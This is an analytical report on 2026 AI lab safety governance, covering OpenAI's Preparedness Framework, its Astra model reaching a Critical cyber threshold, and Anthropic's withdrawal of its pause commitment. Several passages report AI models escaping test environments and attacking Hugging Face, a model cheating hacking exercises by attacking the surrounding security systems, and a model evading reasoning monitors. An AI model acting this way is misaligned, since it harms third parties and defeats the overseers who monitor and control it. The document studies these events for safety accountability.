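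The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work by subject, including biological risks and cybersecurity, among existing teams. Scandinaro would study AI that improves itself, according to IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. Brockman defended the reorganisation as a "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development, as quoted in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. One person told the Financial Times that staff felt "a bubbling sense of anxiety" about whether the company was paying enough attention.

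OpenAI denies the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin for *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The two accounts largely agree that senior staff handle separate subjects, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Constantin worried that no single team had the whole picture any more, and OpenAI answered that one person, Jain, does.

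The timing looked bad because, earlier that summer, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But a company might reorganise after such an accident because it wants better safeguards. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer left in the same period as the safety leaders. One of Axios's sources called the departures an overdue clearing out of weak leaders.

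### Can spreading safety work make it stronger?

Merging a safety team into the teams that build models can help, because a separate safety team may be mostly for show. Superalignment came close to that, since it was publicly celebrated but short of chips. Engineers who know that a safety team exists may also leave safety to it, and hear its objections only when a model is nearly finished and changes are expensive. A biologist who works beside the people training the model can raise a problem months earlier. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the July merger was needed because OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster, which made safety harder to coordinate. Gizmodo, otherwise scornful about the turnover, accepted that a young industry might still be finding out where safety work belongs.

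The biologist now has a manager with a launch date to meet, so a warning that one department would have sent to another could become an argument with the boss. Some risks also involve more than one subject. The attack on Hugging Face was both a cybersecurity problem and a failure to control a model, and specialists who each watch one subject might miss such a combination. Faster releases make both problems worse because everyone has less time to object.

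To judge whether OpenAI has integrated the safety work or lost it, an outsider would want to compare the compute and staff time allocated to it before and after the staff moved. Counting the people who moved isn't enough, because if ten full-time specialists join product teams and then spend one day a week on catastrophic risks, the company has the equivalent of only two full-time specialists working on them.

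The safety teams' authority matters as much as their funding. According to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Jain reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen. Chen, as head of research, may therefore decide disputes between safety and research, although the Preparedness Framework has its own rules for approving a release. The most convincing evidence of the safety staff's authority would be a case in which they delayed a model that Chen wanted to launch. Staff who object informally have less protection. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

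OpenAI's account is strongest on who is responsible, since it has publicly named Jain as the person all the specialists report to. Her responsibility would be clearer if she signed a single assessment of each model covering every catastrophic risk, so that nobody could later say another group was responsible for a missed danger.

Published research is the easiest of these things for outsiders to check, but they need to look for papers on the question OpenAI gave to Superalignment, which was how people can supervise systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI could abandon that question while publishing more safety tests of its current products every year. If the work really moved to other teams, those teams should keep publishing papers on it. The compute pledge will be just as easy to check if, when the four years end in July 2027, OpenAI publishes how much compute it had secured in July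 2023, how much of it went to safety, and which projects it counted.

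## Did OpenAI's Preparedness Framework hold when a model reached its top risk level?

Unlike OpenAI's computing pledge, its Preparedness Framework specifies when the company must act, by setting capability thresholds. At the highest level, called Critical, the framework limits further development of a model as well as its release. For more than two and a half years no model came close to that level, so the strictest rules did not restrict OpenAI. In August 2026, OpenAI's tests of a new model, Astra, suggested that it had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already rewritten the framework once by then, and eleven days later it announced that it was rewriting it again.

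### What changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and its second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), share a basic design but differ in most details. In both, OpenAI chooses a few kinds of catastrophic risk, defines levels within each, and attaches limits to those levels.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical; AI self-improvement |
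| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Release | Only if the risk after safeguards is medium or lower | From High upwards, only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Further development | Only if the risk after safeguards is high or lower | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
| Testing | Before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before each covered release, and earlier if forecasts justify it |
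| Outside checks | Independent audits of the test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and a tester is available |
| Final decision | Chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse it | The same |

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the release limit applied to a model's risk score after the company had added safeguards, so it could release a very capable model if the safeguards brought its score down to medium. Fortune (2025) therefore overstated the change when it reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models.

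The main change is in how OpenAI decides whether safeguards are good enough. In 2023 it promised to repeat the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place, and it had defined the medium risk level. In cybersecurity, a medium-risk model might make attackers twice as fast at key tasks, but it couldn't break into well-defended systems by itself. Since 2025 the safeguards have had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judges what is sufficient. OpenAI called the old method "flawed", and it was partly right. A model that refuses to answer will do badly on a test even if a patient attacker could still get the answer out of it, and the test can't measure protections outside the model, such as identity checks. But the change also removed a fixed limit that outsiders could have held OpenAI to.

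The rule on further development became stricter in one way and looser in another. "Halt further development" is plainer than anything in the 2023 text. However, the 2023 version required safeguards to be working by the time a model reached Critical, while the 2025 halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" them. (A separate clause still requires adequate safeguards during development, so writing them down isn't enough on its own.)

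OpenAI also changed the thresholds, making some stricter and others looser. In 2023, a model reached Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. The 2025 version requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is stricter on OpenAI because a model can reach it more easily. In both versions, a model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. The biology threshold became looser. A model that let anyone make a known biological weapon would have been Critical in 2023, but the 2025 version has no such route and treats help for novices as High. OpenAI also moved the ability to survive and replicate without human control from the Critical level to a list of research subjects, where it doesn't trigger a halt.

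The 2023 version required OpenAI to test a model each time its effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, doubled during training. A training run that raised effective compute eightfold would therefore pass three testing points. The 2025 version has no fixed testing points during training. OpenAI argued that its models now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run. That is a good reason to add other triggers for testing, but a weaker reason to drop this one. OpenAI also stopped promising yearly safety drills and routine tests of models fine-tuned, or given extra training, for a particular kind of misuse. The 2025 version mentions fine-tuning for cases such as when OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The change log lists the end of the drills but does not mention the narrower use of fine-tuning.

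Under both versions, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The group cannot block a decision, and the company's leaders appoint its members. The 2023 version called for the leaders to consult the board about these appointments, and for the Preparedness team to report monthly to the advisory group, the leaders and the board. The 2025 version mentions neither, but it gives employees a new right to request a summary of the test results and the group's advice.

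### Why persuasion disappeared

In the 2023 version, a model would be Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in 2025 because persuasion did not meet its new criteria. A tracked risk had to involve severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the harm had to be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, which ban political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations.

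In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem but did not think this excused OpenAI. His objection is a good one, because usage rules restrain customers, whereas some of the tests OpenAI sketched in 2023 concerned the model itself, including whether it could persuade employees to copy its weights elsewhere. The 2025 version covers part of this danger under other headings, such as deception and the ability to undermine safeguards, but only as subjects for research.

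In May 2026 OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk, this time in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published to meet its obligations under Californian and European rules. OpenAI described its approach to "harmful manipulation" as exploratory and set no risk levels for it. The Preparedness Framework remained in force alongside the new document.

### The competitor clause

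The 2025 version introduced a competitor clause. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protections. It set three conditions:

- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is making the change;
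- its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this.

If a rival's unprotected model is already available, strict limits on OpenAI's model achieve little and may deny a useful tool to defenders, such as the operators of power stations. But the more reckless the rival is, the easier the conditions are to meet. If the rival has no safeguards, the minimum for OpenAI's safeguards is very low, and once the rival's model is available, almost any release by OpenAI adds little to the total risk. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

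The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the clause. But OpenAI may not need the clause, because under the framework the Safety Advisory Group is already supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models, when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could therefore take a careless competitor into account in a routine decision without announcing it.

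### Clearer rules or weaker ones?

OpenAI did not revise the framework because a model had just failed a test. In a February 2025 report on its voluntary commitments, it had already said that a new version would change the framework's thresholds and safeguards (OpenAI, 2025). When it released that version in April, it said that none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards.

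OpenAI argued in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that two levels with definite consequences are easier to use than four. It also introduced Safeguards Reports, which set out how a model could cause severe harm, what protects against each route, how well the protection works and how much risk remains. These reports improve on the first version of the framework, which gave little detail on what adequate protection would look like. OpenAI's explanation for dropping the lower levels is less convincing. It said that "low" and "medium" had played no operational part in its work, but medium had been the highest level at which a model could be released.

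The Decoder linked the update to reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the greater use of automated tests.

Outside analysts had doubted from the start how firm the framework was. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, was very glad that it existed but found it vague, thought the Critical thresholds too high, and warned that it depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman of ailabwatch thought the 2025 version clearly better organised. He particularly welcomed its attention to models that might act against their developers' intentions while still inside the company, but found the proposed protections inadequate. He concluded that the framework wasn't "much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally did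 not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

### Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing in July 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Astra was a different model and was not involved in the incident. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all agentic use of Astra, in which the model takes actions as well as answering questions. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher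 at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution". In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) asked whether the caution had come too late, since OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much other work on Astra. OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that dated mostly from 2023, and reported that OpenAI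 insisted the new measures were more than a reaction to the breach.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached Critical. Astra had scored perfectly on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests run by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

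In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

### What each version required

Under the framework's 2025 version, if Astra reached the Critical risk level, OpenAI had to halt its development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped the work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue. This arguably complied, because OpenAI specified the controls on the same day it announced that Astra might have reached the threshold, so the required halt could end immediately. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped everything except safety work until it had a full standard for Critical models and could explain why that standard was adequate.

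The 2025 version of the framework doesn't settle the matter, because it describes safeguards in detail only for High. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not done so. The closest thing to a published standard is a pair of aims in *Path to Astra*: to stop criminals from using the model for serious attacks, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI published these aims four days after it resumed the large training run for future versions of Astra.

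The trigger for the halt was also weak in early August, when OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule out Critical. The framework asks for extra protection when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, but it explicitly requires a halt only when the model reaches that threshold. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting before it was certain, but it softened its description of the rule. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the released model, says the framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment", which is accurate but leaves out the duty to halt.

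Astra would less clearly have been Critical under the 2023 version. OpenAI's published evidence covers browsers, an operating system and similar targets, which is well short of "all software projects". Astra might have qualified by the second route, if it could carry out a new kind of attack when given a general goal. The 2025 wording probably made the Critical finding easier to reach, so in this respect the rewrite strengthened the rule.

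If Astra had qualified, the older version would have required more. One of its examples describes almost the same case: OpenAI's staff forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, and the company stops training it until safeguards can bring the risk down to High. An independent auditor then confirms the result before the model reaches Critical, if OpenAI can find a suitable one. In 2026, OpenAI reached its conclusion after a few days of tests on a model that already had the abilities, and it strengthened many of the safeguards afterwards.

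The 2023 version would then have allowed a release only if safeguards brought Astra's risk down to medium or lower, whether it started at high or critical. OpenAI published no score for risk after safeguards because it had abandoned that method. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals had been the only protection, the other 8.5% would have made a medium rating hard to justify. But Astra might still have qualified for release, because OpenAI also used separate systems to block dangerous requests, and the 2023 version accepted restricting a model to trusted users as a safeguard.

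The 2023 text also required "dependable evidence" that a Critical model would not begin such attacks unless told to. OpenAI had some evidence, but it is debatable whether it was dependable. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when its usual protections were off, while Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade monitors when told to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures did not prove the model reliable in other settings.

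### What the framework changed

In August, OpenAI was responding to both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results, so not everything it did that month shows that the framework worked. In *Path to Astra*, it tied the two-week training pause to the incident. The new monitoring of training runs also applies to models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had reached only the High level.

The threshold itself affected how OpenAI handled Astra. After 7 August OpenAI monitored every use of Astra with tools, applied its strictest security rules to work on the model, and paused work that didn't comply. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) linked the extra testing and the pause directly to the possible Critical rating. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after that first warning. It said it had delayed parts of the development and release, but because it had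 announced no earlier date, outsiders can't tell how much of the 27 days was delay.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it, because the percentage doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing power. If a company used 30 of its 100 units of computing power to run monitored models, monitoring would take 6 more units. OpenAI told a reporter that it would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

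The restricted release also had a commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group would get the advanced features at first. OpenAI planned to offer them more widely later through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks unrelated to security.

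The framework probably affected the outcome, because it gave OpenAI a definition to test Astra against and a reason to announce the result before release. But OpenAI might have taken most of the same steps without a framework. Its model had just broken into another firm's systems, so it would have wanted to avoid a second incident, and it could also use a Critical rating to advertise how powerful the model was. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI justified the release by its own safeguards and did not invoke the competitor clause.

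In the Astra case, the framework met two of the four tests of a binding commitment, because it had a recognisable trigger and following it required a real sacrifice. The duty was looser, since OpenAI could decide both what counted as a Critical standard and when Astra met it. The last test, whether anyone could insist that OpenAI comply, is the hardest to assess. The board could have reversed the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee could have reviewed it, but OpenAI's three posts about Astra do not mention the board, the committee or what the Safety Advisory Group advised. There was also a dispute that August, covered by Constantin, over whether the Preparedness team still existed.

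### Rewriting a rule while it applies

OpenAI had good reasons to rewrite the framework. The 2025 version lacked detailed safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI had said in advance that it would need to add them. The July incident, in which an internal model did real damage while nobody was monitoring it, exposed another fault. The framework's requirements for models in development depended on thresholds that OpenAI might not know a model had reached. Rules that cover monitoring throughout training, which OpenAI says it wants, would repair this means–ends gap by catching cases that the old rules missed.

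The timing is still a problem. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026, before the company had to make any decision about Astra. By August OpenAI was losing money and research time with every week of delay, and the people who could end the delay also controlled the new wording. Even an honest drafter in that position would find it easy to believe that a clause requiring a halt was crude and out of date.

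As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post about how it contains models during research, tests and monitors them inside the company, and protects them after release. This description of current practice is useful, but OpenAI can change its practice without breaking a promise.

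So far the evidence favours repair in OpenAI's practice, because it now monitors models below Critical, not only Astra. The wording of the halt rule is unchanged, but OpenAI has applied it leniently, which may be an early sign of re-decoupling. If the framework's next version lists the safeguards a Critical model needs and still requires OpenAI to stop until they work, it will be stronger than the version that applied to Astra. If it requires only "safeguards" during development, as the system card put it, OpenAI will have removed the requirement to stop.

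## Why did Anthropic withdraw its commitment to pause?

Anthropic adopted a stopping rule before OpenAI did, in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI has kept the wording of its rule, but Anthropic removed its rule in February 2026, before the rule had ever required a pause, and explained its reasons at length.

### How the pause worked on paper

The 2023 policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 covered more dangerous models, such as one that could help people make biological weapons, and required stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined and planned to specify them as its models improved.

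Such a rule works only if the company can tell that a model is approaching a threshold. Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold. It also wanted a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the first warning from its tests and the point where a model became dangerous. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 600 units of effective compute. The tests should then give a warning at 100 units. If a model passes at 90 units, Anthropic must test it again by 360, when the tests should give a warning well before the model reaches 600.

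Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to wait if a model needed safeguards that the company hadn't finished. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, an online discussion of the policy, quotes Anthropic's 2023 statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic made smaller revisions in 2024 and 2025, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public promise not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards. If the ASL-3 safeguards were late, the company could use quicker temporary measures, but only if those measures kept the risk acceptable.

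Anthropic never announced a pause under these rules, but the prospect of one affected its work. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build classifiers, separate systems that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, had wanted this effect from the start. In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to develop the idea of such policies, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) lists "forcing functions" as their first goal. A company that can't release its next model until the safeguards exist has a strong reason to build them. The rule tied releases to safeguards in this way, and removing it separated them again.

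### The exception for rivals

The pause had an exception from the beginning, and Anthropic widened it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, quotes both versions of the exception. In version 1, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help to stop it.

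Under version 2, published in October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" protections. The exception no longer required a bad actor or an emergency, so an ordinary competitor with weaker security could trigger it. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

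The commitment therefore imposed a clear duty to pause, at a potentially enormous cost, but the trigger was vague above ASL-3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decided whether Anthropic had met its requirements. The board could rewrite the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the board. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

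### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. For each capability threshold, it lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and, separately, recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic believes these recommendations would keep catastrophic risk low, but it does not promise to follow them if its rivals do not.

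Anthropic's own commitments are similar to the industry recommendations for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry recommendation too.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans are far apart for models that could automate or dramatically speed up research, including AI research. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, not even a powerful state or the company's own chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans for this threshold are mostly projects. It would run ambitious security research, record all its critical AI development and search the records for threats, assess its models' alignment, and get better at finding "jailbreaks", which trick a model past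 its safeguards. Anthropic could complete all of these projects and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic also moved a security standard from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. The standard is Level 4 on a scale for protecting model weights defined by RAND, an American research institute, and is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. It corresponded to the ASL-4 security standard in the old policy.

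| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | No training or release without adequate safeguards, with an exception for careless rivals | A duty to delay in two situations that depend on rivals | Dropped as a general rule |
| RAND Security Level 4 | Anthropic's own future standard | Industry recommendation | Dropped as a company commitment |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Required whatever rivals do | Kept |
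| Safeguards for later models | Two levels ahead | Next level only | Partly dropped |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No such threshold | Dropped |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not listed | Dropped |
| Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymous reporting, yearly check of procedures | Yes | Yes | Kept |
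| Public safety goals | None in this form | Frontier Safety Roadmap | Added |
| Assessment of overall risk | Separate reports on abilities and safeguards | Risk Report every three to six months | Added |
| Full outside review of risk assessments | Not required | Required in some cases | Added |
| Better safeguards at a rival | No rule | A significant effort to match them at similar cost | Added |

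In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic publicly lists goals and grades its own progress toward them. The company calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and says they are not hard commitments. It also promises to try not to weaken goals merely because it has failed to reach them.

Risk Reports cover every public model, along with internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies already create, the board and the LTBT must also approve the report.

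Version 3.0 requires outside review of a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model (one that has crossed the threshold for speeding up AI research) and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic. It sees an almost complete copy and may publish criticism, but it can't stop a release.

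Appendix A contains what remains of the pause commitment. Anthropic promises to delay development and release if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model and it can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are worse.

Those two situations leave out a likely one. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each about to build a highly capable model, and one rival has excellent safeguards while the other has poor ones. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. The default has also changed when nobody knows how careful the rivals are. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it had grounds to use the exception, but under version 3.0 it may continue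 unless it has strong evidence that one of the two situations applies.

### Do the reasons support the change?

Anthropic found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty weakened its case for asking governments and other companies to act.

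This explains why the thresholds failed to create a consensus about risk. It is a weaker reason to drop the pause, because Anthropic had found that it could follow its rules under uncertainty by assuming that a model had crossed the threshold. The new policy isn't clearer either. It replaces specific controls with a "strong argument" for safety, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument.

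Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time models became very dangerous. It says they turned towards competitiveness and economic growth instead. California, New York and the European Union did begin to require safety frameworks, and Anthropic counts this as a success for the RSP. But requiring developers to publish a framework doesn't stop a reckless rival. Karnofsky thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely. Williams and Freund reply that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has.

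The most important argument is about rivals. If Anthropic stopped for six months and nobody else did, developers with weaker protections would still build models with the same dangerous abilities, and Anthropic might lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. One executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real.

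But the old policy already contained an exception for this case, and Anthropic admitted in version 3.0 that the situation had not yet arisen. Williams and Freund feared that if Anthropic had kept the pause and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. The new policy doesn't remove that incentive, because Anthropic can still use the same argument to justify going ahead, but it must now publish the argument and get it past the board and the LTBT.

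Anthropic's evidence that one company can't meet the higher requirements is also incomplete. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. But the standard Anthropic moved to its recommendations was Level 4. Level 4 may be too expensive for a company whose rivals don't adopt it, but RAND's judgement about Level 5 doesn't prove that.

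Finally, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could mean very costly safeguards or a pause. There is some evidence of this pressure. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level AI researcher, but added that ruling out this ability was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold for this ability.

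The timing looks convenient, though Anthropic avoided little immediate work. Crossing the threshold would have required it to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. It had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that same day. A company should be more honest about whether its models have crossed a threshold when crossing it requires less of the company, but this also makes the threshold matter less.

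Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but became more positive after studying it. They compared three options: keep the commitment to pause and obey it, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and add new duties. They preferred the third because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises that a company won't follow. They warned that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might copy the withdrawal without the added transparency.

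Their comparison leaves out a fourth option. Nothing in the Roadmap or the Risk Reports depends on removing the pause, so Anthropic could have added both, kept the pause as the default and let the board and the LTBT publicly approve any exception. The company could still have avoided pausing, but it would have had to explain each exception. Williams and Freund themselves suggest less demanding commitments that Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level.

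### Had Anthropic promised a firmer pause than it meant?

Karnofsky expected people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the policy was more binding.

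Critics think that Anthropic encouraged this impression. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that in almost every conversation he had with Anthropic employees about the RSP, they called it an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. He said Karnofsky was an exception and had been clear and consistent. Another reader disagreed about Karnofsky, noting that he had written a report in favour of if-then commitments.

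Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked how far Anthropic had broken promises and how far it had benefited from people who believed them. He noted that Karnofsky, who defended the change, hadn't worked at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Karnofsky can therefore honestly say he never regarded the policy as a binding promise, even though the colleagues who recommended it to outsiders may have believed it was one.

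Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI's dangers, responded that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. He asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post asked where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand. Calling the policy empty also goes too far, since the ASL-3 requirements had produced real safeguards, which Anthropic kept.

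The charge that Anthropic misled people is largely fair. Anthropic disclosed the exception, so anyone who read the whole policy could see that the pause was conditional. But it put the commitment in the opening lines and the exception in a footnote, and Williams and Freund conclude that it failed to correct a widespread misunderstanding. A reader in 2025 would reasonably have expected Anthropic to invoke the exception if a rival forced it to, not to remove the rule before that happened.

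### Five versions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July. It described version 3.1, on 2 April, as mostly a clarification. It added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate and would "strongly consider" doing so in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. This is a useful statement of intent, but Anthropic can consider a pause, decide against it and still comply.

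Version 3.2, on 29 April, strengthened outside scrutiny. It gave the LTBT the right to request a review of any Risk Report, approve the choice of reviewers, and receive regular briefings. Under version 3.0, Anthropic only had to consult the LTBT about reviewers.

In version 3.3, on 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is harder, but the weapon only needs to be about as destructive as COVID-19.

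Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, weakened one internal check. Anthropic had promised to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. The change may be sensible because the company has grown and its secrets have become more sensitive, but fewer people can now tell whether the public version leaves out something important. In the same update, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in its public reports.

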